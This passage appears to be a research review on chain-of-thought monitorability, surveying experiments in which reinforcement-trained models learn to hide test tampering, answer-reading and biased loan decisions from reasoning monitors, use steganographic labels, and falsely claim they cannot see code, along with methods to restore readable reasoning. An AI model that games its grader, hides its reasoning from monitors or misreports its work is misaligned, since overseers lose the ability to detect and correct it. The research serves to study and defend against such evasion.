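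It would be hard for developers to keep the early advantage by stopping the penalty before the reasoning becomes misleading. The researchers could identify that point only because they had a separate measure of cheating. Most real tasks have no such measure, and the monitor's flags would look reassuring both before and after that point. For this reason OpenAI, which recommended against strong pressure on reasoning, also urged extreme caution with light pressure. To keep reasoning monitorable, developers might have to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive inference, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

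The researchers acknowledge that such a simple cheat was easy to hide from a monitor that read only the reasoning. They thought their frontier model's more elaborate cheats would be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, though they expected models to get better at this.

### The same comparison on small open models

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* made a similar comparison on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and gives exact figures. Each task had a flaw that the researchers put there or left open:

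- In a Python task, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see. A third, hidden test showed whether the code worked in general.
- In a mathematics task, the grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
- In a translation task, the model had to express a mathematical statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the result compiled, so a trivial statement would do.

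The monitor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output. The figures below are end-of-training averages over three runs, or two for Qwen on the Lean task. Each cell shows the result with the task reward alone, followed by the result with the task reward plus a reward for looking honest to the monitor.

| Task and model | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Genuine solutions |
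|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Qwen 7B | 95.7% → 72.0% | 92.5% → 28.5% | 3.3% → 25.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 99.1% → 96.9% | 31.9% → 6.4% | 0.6% → 1.4% |
| Lean, Qwen 7B | 85.1% → 98.4% | 16.0% → 0.8% | 13.6% → 0.6% |
| Lean, Gemma 12B | 83.2% → 97.6% | 17.1% → 1.9% | 10.4% → 0.6% |

The Python result is very close to OpenAI's. Cheating fell by about a quarter and honest solutions became more common, but the monitor stopped working. Its accuracy of 28.5% is almost exactly what a monitor would score by labelling every attempt honest, since 28% of attempts were not cheats. The timing is also similar, with the model cheating less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learning to evade the monitor and going back to cheating.

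The other rows are less clear. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor already performed badly when nothing rewarded the model for fooling it, so the penalty can explain only the last part of the decline. (Experiments with output-only rewards deal with the rest.) Penalising reasoning also does not always reduce cheating. In the Lean tasks, the runs that included the monitor ended with more cheating and almost no faithful translations for both models.

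These set-ups favoured cheating. Before the Python runs, the researchers briefly trained the model on code that games its tests. For the mathematics runs, the prompt hinted at the flaw, and the researchers kept only problems that a small Llama model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts. Honest attempts therefore seldom earned the reward, so penalising stated cheating gave the model little reason to switch to honest work. The runs are good evidence that obfuscation can happen, but not of how often it would happen in ordinary training.

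The damage may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar trained a Qwen model in a similar Python task and chose a version whose reasoning revealed so little that a monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheats. Further training to make the reasoning more informative raised the share caught to 37.4%, with few extra false alarms.

### When two rewards conflict

DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in a single language also depended on the chain of thought, but it is hard to see how it would teach a model to hide cheating. A 2026 framework explains why such rewards might differ from OpenAI's penalty. It assumes that models initially describe the important steps of their reasoning, and covers what would push them away from doing so. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites the framework as background to its experiments.

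With the letters used earlier, suppose the total reward is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) + R_{\text{cot}}(x,z).$$

The output reward $R_{\text{out}}$ favours any computation that leads to a good answer, while the reasoning reward $R_{\text{cot}}$ favours certain text in the reasoning. The framework compares the two rewards before training.

The rewards conflict if text that scores well on $R_{\text{cot}}$ cannot describe the computation that scores well on $R_{\text{out}}$. In OpenAI's experiment, for example, editing the tests earned the output reward, but any honest description of the edit lost the reasoning reward. A model can earn both rewards in such a case only if its text does not accurately describe its computation.

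The two rewards are orthogonal if some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately. For example, a reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal to a reward for passing tests, because a model can say that it is cheating as clearly in capitals as in lower case. DeepSeek's language reward also appears to be orthogonal.

The rewards are aligned if writing the favoured text makes the model do work that improves its output. For example, penalising faulty steps in a mathematical derivation aligns the rewards if sound steps lead to more correct answers. Process supervision aims to do this.

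The classification applies to a pair of rewards. A penalty on thoughts about editing tests conflicts with the output reward only if editing tests increases that reward. If the grader restored the original tests before running them, editing them would no longer increase the output reward, and this conflict would disappear.

The framework's developers tested it on two tasks, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In one task, the model had to put a backdoor, a hidden weakness, into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and reported which side ended up on top, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The developers classified each pair of rewards in advance as in conflict, orthogonal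 or aligned. Monitorability collapsed for the pairs in conflict and stayed high for the others.

In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a penalty on length. The model shortened its notes until a reader could no longer be sure what they meant. No reward penalised thoughts about the coin, so a developer who only wanted shorter reasoning could cause the same problem. The severity of the penalty presumably matters, since a mild one might remove only repetition.

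The framework is easiest to apply to rewards for form, such as language or layout. To apply it to a penalty on bad intentions, a developer has to know whether the output reward favours acting on them, and so has to know the grader's flaws. OpenAI's researchers knew the flaws because they had allowed the edits themselves. A developer who adds the penalty as a precaution against unknown flaws can't tell whether the rewards conflict, and would have repaired any flaws they knew about. The framework also doesn't predict how a model will resolve a conflict. In OpenAI's run, the model did so partly by solving more tasks honestly.

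### Penalising words that the model needs

A model can edit a test just as well without stating the plan in its reasoning. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) instead tested cases in which the model needed the penalised content to get the right answer. Their monitor checked the reasoning against a list of forbidden strings.

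One task was to multiply two numbers, and the researchers penalised a list of symbols and words for multiplication. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters switched to an expression that was not on the list. The researchers lengthened the list twice, finally to about 70 entries, and each time the model found another way to write multiplication. Nothing suggests that a human reader would have had trouble following the model's reasoning.

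Skaf and colleagues also used a coin-flip task, in which they penalised the model for naming the two sides of the coin in its reasoning. In a successful run, the model replaced the names with arbitrary labels and answered 98% of questions correctly. To check whether the model relied on these labels, the researchers began its reasoning with a fixed label, regardless of the coin's true state. Accuracy dropped to about 55%, close to guessing, so the model was using the labels to keep track of the coin. The researchers call such reasoning steganographic, meaning that the text carries information the monitor cannot detect.

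In a third set of runs, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story believed, and lost reward for using certain characters' names. It began to refer to those characters in other ways, and did the same for characters whose names had never appeared in training. Its accuracy dipped while it was dropping the names and recovered as it adopted the substitutes. Skaf and colleagues worry that a penalty on something trivial, such as swearing, might teach a habit of evasion that extends to serious matters. Their result shows a much smaller transfer, from some names to others.

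Longer calculations may be harder to disguise. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes a task with simple equations in which models earned extra reward if a monitor wrongly predicted that they would fail. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to leave out steps, and the monitor rejected nearly all its reasoning. But the model could not always do the missing steps internally, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. The 7-billion-parameter version could fool the monitor almost completely without this loss of accuracy. When the researchers instructed the monitor to allow for missing steps, the larger model took much longer to fool it but eventually did so 90% of the time.

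That comparison bears on the argument that a model cannot hide a plan it must write down. Hiding its work made the smaller model perform much worse, as the argument predicts, but a model with a little more than twice the parameters avoided most of that loss. The problems were sums with one unknown, and it would presumably take longer for models to become able to hide a plan with hundreds of dependent steps.

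### How much pressure it takes

The experiments do not establish a threshold below which a penalty is safe. Obfuscation became a problem about a quarter of the way through OpenAI's run and at a similar point in the Python replication, but the length of a training run is arbitrary, so the agreement means little. Models can also take a long time to learn to obfuscate. The framework's developers found conflicting rewards much harder to optimise than the others, and suggest that this explains why obfuscation did not appear in some earlier experiments.

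To get their coin-flip result, Skaf and colleagues introduced the penalties in stages after the model had begun to learn the task, adjusted the training to keep its outputs varied, and penalised very short responses so that the model could not simply stop reasoning. Even so, only one of three runs learned the task within six hours. A crude penalty in a normal training run might often fail to produce this kind of hidden reasoning, at least in a model this small.

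*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic study of penalty strength, but it penalised outputs. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model it trained had no chain of thought, so the results apply to reasoning only by analogy. The model could cheat on coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and a monitor penalised it for this. The cheating persisted when penalties were too weak or too rare. Strong or frequent penalties suppressed more of it, but they also more often taught the model to evade the monitor, because the monitor's verdict came to dominate the reward.

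Their results also qualify Josh Levy's suggestion that OpenAI's monitor would have done better if it had seen the code. The language-model judge in this study read the code, yet most runs still ended in cheating. The share of cheats with explanatory text after the program rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one, and the judge was slightly more likely to pass cheats with such text. The correlation was tiny, so the text can explain only a small part of the evasion.

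Whether the monitor's mistakes followed a pattern mattered more. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had scored at least as high before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors. With the 90% version, an honest attempt earned a higher expected reward (about 1.25) than cheating (0.8). Easier problems also reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. If the same holds for reasoning, developers could gain more from making honest work more rewarding than from increasing the penalty.

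Chance also affects the results. Zhou and Tao penalised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for settling on its answer too early. They measured this by cutting the reasoning short, having the model answer from that point and checking whether the answer matched its final one. Early commitment was a warning sign because the main cheat in their coding task, writing in the answer to the one visible test, takes little thought. They tried two versions of the penalty, with three runs each. All six runs ended with a median early-commitment score of zero, the best possible, but cheating made up 9% to 16% of attempts in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. Each version of the penalty produced both outcomes.

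The models that cheated had learned to open with generic planning and put off the answer until after the point where the monitor checked. Only hidden tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones. Zhou and Tao caution that training stopped after 120 steps, and that the better runs might have switched to cheating if it had continued. Their penalty also compared attempts only with one another, which made a score of zero easy to reach.

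### What a silent cheat leaves open

Low recall does not show how a model cheats. OpenAI's penalised model may have planned the edit in text that GPT-4o misread, or it may have decided internally and written unrelated reasoning. Skaf and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities for the coin task by tampering with the labels, but Baker and colleagues report no such test. The difference matters for longer plans, which a model may be unable to work out internally but could still disguise in its text.

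None of these experiments tests whether a model that has learned to hide that it edits tests will also hide other misbehaviour, such as an attempt to copy its own weights. None of them applies a weak or occasional penalty to a frontier model's reasoning either, which is the case developers most need to know about. The closest evidence on this case comes from training runs in which Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning.

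## Experiments in which the reward sees only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when developers penalise only its outputs. The paper tested output-only penalties as a possible way to avoid obfuscation, whereas OpenAI had penalised the reasoning itself.

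### A penalty on explanations

The paper grew out of a smaller study, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, on logic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost some reward each time it used the word "detector" in the explanation that came with the answer. No grader received the reasoning, but the word became rarer there too, and in one run it disappeared.

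The disappearance of a word from the reasoning does not show that a model is hiding a cheat, so the researchers also built a task that the model could pass only by cheating. The model had to find the largest connected group of ones in a grid and submit its size to a checking script. The researchers added a random number to the stored answer, so an honest calculation always failed. To pass, the model had to read the answer in the script or change the script to accept any answer. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model kept reading the variable and its success rate did not fall.

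In another version, GPT-4.1-mini judged the model's explanations, with the commands removed, and penalised those that clearly revealed that the model was reading the script. The researchers also used this judge to measure, but not penalise, open admissions in the reasoning. The score for these fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, and the model's success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. In a run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 while the success rate was 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. The model sometimes read the checking code and falsely wrote in the same turn that it could not see it.

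Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied with several reservations. The cheat needed little or no reasoning, the model practised only one task, and cheating was the only way to earn the task reward. The penalty was also about as close to grading reasoning as an output penalty can be, because it depended only on what the model said about its actions. Shah suggested that the lower success rate might even be good news, if rewards that encourage hiding also make models worse at their tasks, but the longer run weakens that suggestion. Tomek Korbak pointed out that a model can stop using a single word everywhere by making it less likely in general, which would not work for subtler kinds of hiding.

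The later paper used three settings and averaged each result over ten runs. In one, Qwen3-8B again submitted puzzle answers to a script that it had to read to succeed. The researchers penalised either the word "verifier" in its output or, using a judge, any talk of reading the script. With either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the right answer, but a monitor found fewer mentions of the script in its reasoning. In another, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had chosen at random, so it had to rely on a hint, such as a remark from a professor. After they penalised outputs that mentioned the hint, the model still used it but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

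The remaining setting is weaker evidence. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factored the derivatives of polynomials and lost reward if its output contained the derivative in expanded form. The expanded form also disappeared from its reasoning. In the comments on *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the researchers' summary of the paper, one researcher agreed that this "is not an example of obfuscation". The model was penalized for writing the expanded form, and it had stopped doing so. The result still suggests that a penalty on outputs can change how a model works through a problem.

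In all three settings, the model could succeed without writing the penalised content in its reasoning. The researchers therefore see no conflict with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need.

### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

The paper traces spillover to two parts of the training update. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for the task and $P(y)$ the penalty on the output, so that the total reward is $R(x,y) - P(y)$. With the earlier gradient for output-only rewards, the penalty contributes

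$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[P(y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

The term with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)$ makes penalised outputs less likely after a given chain of thought, as the developer intends. But the update also changes the shared parameters used to generate the reasoning. The researchers call this parametric spillover.

The term with $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ acts on the reasoning itself. It makes a chain of thought less likely whenever a penalised output follows it. Averaged over the possible outputs, it becomes

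$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\bar P(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar P(x,z)$ is the average penalty after the model has written $z$. Because a model writes its output with the reasoning in view, open reasoning tends to lead to open answers, and $\bar P$ is then higher for open reasoning. The researchers call the result conditional spillover.

The basket test from earlier illustrates this. Suppose the model edits the test and all tests pass, which earns a reward of 1. The grader doesn't read the reasoning, but it subtracts 0.5 if the closing message to the user admits the edit. After candid reasoning ("If I change the expected value to 5, the test will pass"), the message admits the edit 60% of the time. After disguised reasoning ("The expected value looks out of date"), it does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7 with candid reasoning and 0.95 with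 disguised reasoning. If the two were equally common at first, resampling in proportion to reward would reduce the share of candid reasoning from 50% to 42% after one round.

Conditional spillover stops if the model learns to leave the edit out of its message regardless of its reasoning. $\bar P$ is then the same for both versions, so the expected pressure on the reasoning is zero. But the candid wording may already be rare by then, and an output-only reward gives the model no incentive to return to it.

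### Separate models and separate rewards

To prevent parametric spillover, the researchers used a method proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, which they call "mind and face". One model, the mind, writes the reasoning, and another, the face, writes the output, so training the face to avoid an admission cannot change the mind's parameters. This worked only partly in the first study, where it brought the phrase "ground truth" back into the reasoning in five of ten runs on the terminal task.

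Separating the models doesn't prevent conditional spillover, because the mind still loses reward when the face writes something the grader penalises. For this the paper adds "reward targeting", which removes the penalty from the term that trains the reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \big(R(x,y)-P(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

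In the basket example, the candid and the disguised reasoning would now both earn 1, and only the closing message would feel the penalty.

With both methods together, spillover disappeared in the script task and the reward stayed high. In the polynomial task, the expanded derivative mostly returned to the reasoning and the reward did not fall. In the hint task, the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it did without any penalty, but the training reward was close to zero. Since that reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty, the model may have stopped answering correctly, or penalties may have cancelled the task reward. Each method alone also kept the hint visible in that task but lowered the reward. The abstract of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* describes the methods as improving the trade-off between monitorability and performance, but the paper limits this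 claim to two of the three settings.

Reward targeting also has a drawback in principle. A penalty on harmful outputs normally reinforces reasoning that steers the model away from harm, such as a reminder to check who might get hurt. With reward targeting, the penalty doesn't reinforce that reasoning, so the output stage has to learn to avoid harm largely without it. Running separate models for reasoning and output is also more expensive, and nobody in these studies tried either method on a frontier model. The researchers recommend such tests, and ask developers whose safety arguments rely on readable reasoning to explain how they dealt with spillover.

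### When training makes reasoning more revealing

These experiments all penalised how an output looked. Rewarding only correct answers can have the opposite effect, at least for a while. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on tasks in mathematics, code, science and instruction following. For the instruction-following tasks, a program checked whether each response met stated constraints. The models were rewarded for correctness, with only a small bonus for laying out their reasoning and answer in the required format.

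To measure monitorability, the researchers mostly added misleading hints to test questions, for example that a Stanford professor favours answer B. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

$$\text{TPR} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{0}\,\text{TNR}_{1}}.$$

TPR is the share of hint-following answers that the monitor flags, adjusted for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. $\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of answers the monitor does not flag when there is no hint, and $\text{TNR}_1$ is the share it does not flag when the model saw a hint but did not follow it. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

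The gains below are averaged over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 training steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is measured from that best score.

| Training data | Early gain (to step 300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
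| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Scores vary at random from one checkpoint to the next, so picking the best checkpoint inflates the early gains somewhat. The differences between rows are more informative. Varied data helped, especially late in training, and so did instruction-following data. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made its reasoning harder to monitor on code questions and slightly harder even on science questions.

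Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After training on the other three kinds of data, Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.542 and the smaller model reached 0.420. With a further stage of instruction following, the peaks were 0.639 and 0.566, though these models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. However, training on instruction following alone made the smaller model much worse at other tasks.

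The correlation between task performance and monitorability was weak, and in several domains negative. The difficulty of the problems mattered more. After 400 steps of mathematics training, the smaller model's monitorability score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a medium set and 0.21 with hard ones. Allowing up to 8,192 tokens per response instead of 4,096 lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability to training that narrows the model's behaviour by concentrating probability on a few patterns of reasoning that work. On hard problems the model rarely succeeds, so training has few working patterns to reinforce.

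They also found a reason to be cautious about the hint scores. At checkpoints with higher scores, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, as measured by the network's attention weights, and the answer drew less on the reasoning. A model could therefore score well by responding closely to everything in its prompt, including hints, without its answer depending more on its reasoning. To check, the researchers altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, this second measure rose and fell with the hint scores on most tasks. The two measures agreed less consistently for the smaller model.

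### Behaviour that nothing in the prompt suggests

A hint sits in the prompt, where the model can easily mention it and a monitor can look for the mention. A habit that the model has picked up from its reward has no such counterpart. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied habits of this kind by training pairs of models on identical prompts. One model's reward matched the instructions and the other's contradicted them:

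- The prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward paid only for exceeding it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of a Gemini and a Claude response that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured a score of 0.9 for Gemini.
- The prompt asked for correct code, and the flawed reward paid only for code that passed some of ten tests and failed others.

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Under the flawed rewards, they broke the instructions in at least 93% of attempts on the first two tasks and in 59% to 67% on the coding task. No reward penalised any wording in the reasoning or the output. Even so, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged 18% of the violations. The average score was 0.13, using the same kind of formula as in the hint tests.

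In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". When judging responses, the models rarely discussed which company's model had written them, and a stronger monitor caught no more of the bias than a weaker one. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, so the contradiction itself was not the cause.

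Their rewards were extreme, since they gave zero or negative reward for following the instructions, whereas a real flawed grader usually rewards honest success too. The results still look very different from OpenAI's baseline run, in which the model stated its plans more and more openly. One likely reason is that tampering with tests takes a decision and specific edits, while a model can drift towards longer answers without planning to. However, models can describe such habits. When the researchers retrained the models with a description of the actual reward in half of the prompts, the monitor caught 85% of violations.

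The same explanation may also apply to the mathematics and Lean runs in the information-theory study, where the monitor did badly even when nothing rewarded the models for fooling it. A model doesn't need to write out any calculation to answer with a negative number or to produce a trivial statement that compiles.

### Reasoning left over from training

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined an even simpler habit. They had Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model, write out its reasoning and then approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on the layout of the response and on whether the verdict was correct, which always meant approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learned this rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of new applications.

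The model never gave nationality as a reason for its decisions. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a recap of the application. The stated reasons changed to suit the verdict. In two applications that differed only in nationality, a 65-year-old administrator spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called the shortfall a minor concern when he was Canadian, but cited it and his approaching retirement as grounds for rejection when he was American.

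*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, which took its loan example from this study, compares such text to a vestigial organ that training never removed. The essay predicted that the trained model could do the task without its reasoning, and Arditi tested this by making it answer immediately. It still followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions to give only a verdict. Since about half the applicants were Canadian, guessing would give 50%.

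Another of Arditi's tests complicates the comparison. The researchers took finished reasoning that did not mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the application, and had the model give a new verdict. About 85% of verdicts stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its reasoning rather than the application. That share fell to 75% when the model could add to the reasoning first, and to about 37% when the researchers also deleted the second half of the reasoning.

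The two tests are compatible if the model can reach its verdict by either route. A commenter suggested that the model settles on a verdict from the nationality, writes an excuse for it and then reads the verdict back from the excuse. The commenter expected longer or more varied training to gradually remove this reliance on the text. In the meantime, "vestigial" is a slightly misleading word for the reasoning, because it is still useful to the model, though not as an account of the applicant's finances. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that reasoning text can be an important part of the process that produces an answer without faithfully explaining that process.

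What the model wrote before training also affects what it says afterwards. Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules based on age, gender, education, occupation and net income. Training usually made the model cite the relevant attribute more often if citing it had tended to go with correct verdicts at the start, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. A model that learned to approve only people with negative net income still talked about income a lot. It described small surpluses as too thin to support a loan and small deficits as nothing to worry about. Each assessment sounds reasonable by itself, so a reader can detect the rule only by comparing applications.

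A monitor that takes ungraded reasoning literally may accept a false reason, like the administrator's age, or assume that a true statement influenced the model's behavior when the model would have acted the same way without it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that even the open plans to tamper with tests in OpenAI's baseline run may have had no such influence, because the model announced them so promptly that it may no longer have needed to think about them. Such a statement is still useful to a monitor looking for cheating, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would have to write down its next plan. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the underlying problem to training that rewards the model for accurate answers but not for basing them on its reasoning.

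The essay advises readers to ask why text like this coincided with high reward during training, rather than how it helped the model reach its answer. For the loan model, that means looking at many decisions together. Arditi and colleagues note that approval rates by nationality would easily reveal the bias without the model's reasoning, but only to someone who already suspected nationality mattered and thought to calculate them.

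## Experiments that train reasoning to be more informative

A blanket rule against training on reasoning would also forbid training meant to make the reasoning more revealing. Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Qualcomm, think such training is possible and may be necessary. Their February 2026 paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, describes the Python, mathematics and Lean runs in which small models learned to look honest to a monitor while cheating. The researchers also tested two rewards meant to prevent this. In October, Bakker and Anwar turned one of these rewards into a separate training stage for repairing reasoning that other training has damaged.

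### Rewarding a correct verdict

One of the rewards is +1 if a monitor's verdict on whether the model cheated matches a reliable label, and −1 if it doesn't. The model therefore gets as much from this reward when it cheats and admits it as when it works honestly and the monitor judges that it didn't cheat.

In the Python runs, Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the rewards for passing the visible tests (1) and for looking honest (+1 or −1). An honest solution that passes and convinces the monitor earns 3. A cheating solution earns 1 whether or not the monitor catches it, because the two monitor-based rewards cancel out. Even an honest attempt that fails the tests earns 2 if the monitor believes it. The labels therefore discourage cheating by themselves, so the runs can't show how much of any improvement comes from franker reasoning.

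A developer with reliable labels could put them in the output grader. An earlier abstract of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proposed the accuracy reward as a method, but the current version treats it as an optimistic reference point. Bakker and Anwar also cite earlier work that found only limited and inconsistent gains from rewarding monitor accuracy. They suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning.

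### Reasoning that predicts the output

The other reward needs no labels or monitor. It is based on conditional mutual information, the extra information about the output that the reasoning adds to the prompt:

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The numerator is the probability of the output after this particular chain of thought. The denominator is the output's probability averaged over all the chains of thought the model might write for the prompt.

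In the basket test, suppose the model can do only two things, repair the function or edit the test.

| Behaviour | Information |
|---|---|
| Does each half the time, and always announces which | 1 bit |
| Does each half the time, and announces the wrong one in a tenth of cases | 0.53 bits |
| Does each half the time, and gives no clue which | 0 bits |
| Always edits the test, and always says so | 0 bits |
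| Does each half the time, but writes "repair" before every edit and "edit" before every repair | 1 bit |

When the announcement is always right, the output has a probability of 1 with the reasoning and ½ without it, so the score is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1. A model that always edits the test gets a score of zero, even though it openly says it will, because its output is already certain without the reasoning. (The actual reward compares whole texts, so two differently worded edits count as different outputs.) The reversed code in the last row scores as high as plain speech because the score doesn't depend on what the words mean.

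High mutual information is not the same as high monitorability. Xiong and colleagues linked gains in monitorability to models converging on fewer patterns of reasoning, and less varied outputs lower the maximum possible mutual information.

Anwar and colleagues show how the two are related. With $A$ for the attribute that a monitor looks for, such as cheating,

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)=I(Z;A\mid X)+I(Z;Y\mid A,X).$$

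If the first term on the right is zero, reading the reasoning can't help even an ideal monitor judge that attribute. But training can raise the total by increasing only the second term. For example, a model could list all its variable names in its reasoning without mentioning that it is about to cheat. The researchers prove that if training only adds information to the reasoning, no attribute becomes harder for an ideal monitor to predict, and at least one becomes easier. However, the reward doesn't guarantee that training will only add information.

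To estimate the quantity, they have the model make $n=16$ attempts at each prompt. The score for attempt $i$ is

$$\hat I_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_k)\right],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output. An attempt scores well if its output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. The researchers scale this score, cap it and add it to the other rewards.

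### Training with the monitor still in the reward

In the main test, Anwar and colleagues kept the reward for looking honest, which had taught the models to obfuscate, and added one of the new rewards. For comparison, they trained models with an accurate grader and no monitor. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that were cheats, followed by the share that were genuine solutions.

| Task (Qwen 7B) | Looking honest | Plus accuracy reward | Plus information reward | Accurate grader only |
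|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 72.0% / 25.4% | 5.5% / 79.3% | 11.9% / 71.2% | 7.0% / 78.3% |
| Mathematics | 96.9% / 1.4% | 0.7% / 25.6% | 1.3% / 19.0% | 2.6% / 23.6% |
| Lean | 98.4% / 0.6% | 6.3% / 31.9% | 25.8% / 23.3% | 7.2% / 34.1% |

The information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks without using labels. It produced fewer genuine solutions than the accurate grader, so repairing the grader is still better when developers can do it. Other small models gave similar results. On the Lean task, for example, cheating by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma ended at 18.4% with the information reward and 97.6% without it.

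The runs give weaker evidence that the information reward kept the reasoning monitorable than that it discouraged cheating. The monitor's accuracy was 88.9% on Python, 94.3% on mathematics and 51.2% on Lean, far higher than without the reward. But the share of honest attempts was also far higher, and a monitor that called every attempt honest would have scored 88.1%, 98.7% and 74.2%.

Ratings by another model, GPT-5.4-mini, are more helpful. It scored how completely the reasoning covered the steps needed to reach the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the information reward raised the average score from 1.7 to 2.6 on Python and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean, but hardly changed it on mathematics.

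The reward's strength needed careful tuning. When the reward was too strong, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning became very simple, and its code often failed even the visible tests.

### Repairing reasoning that other training has damaged

In the October experiments, Bakker and Anwar trained on mutual information without any task reward, monitor or label. They changed the method to concentrate on the least informative three quarters of attempts, so that a model couldn't raise its average by improving reasoning that was already clear. They also limited how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought could drift from the starting model's. If the model began using "repair" to mean "edit", for example, its output after that word would change, and the method would penalize it.

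One experiment started with a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to shorten its reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, that training had cut the median chain of thought from 881 tokens to 261 and lowered a judge's monitorability score, which combined completeness and legibility, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair stage raised the score to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Another run, from a less compressed version of the model, recovered 75% on the science questions but reversed nearly two thirds of the reduction in tokens. Some of the recovery probably just reflects longer reasoning.

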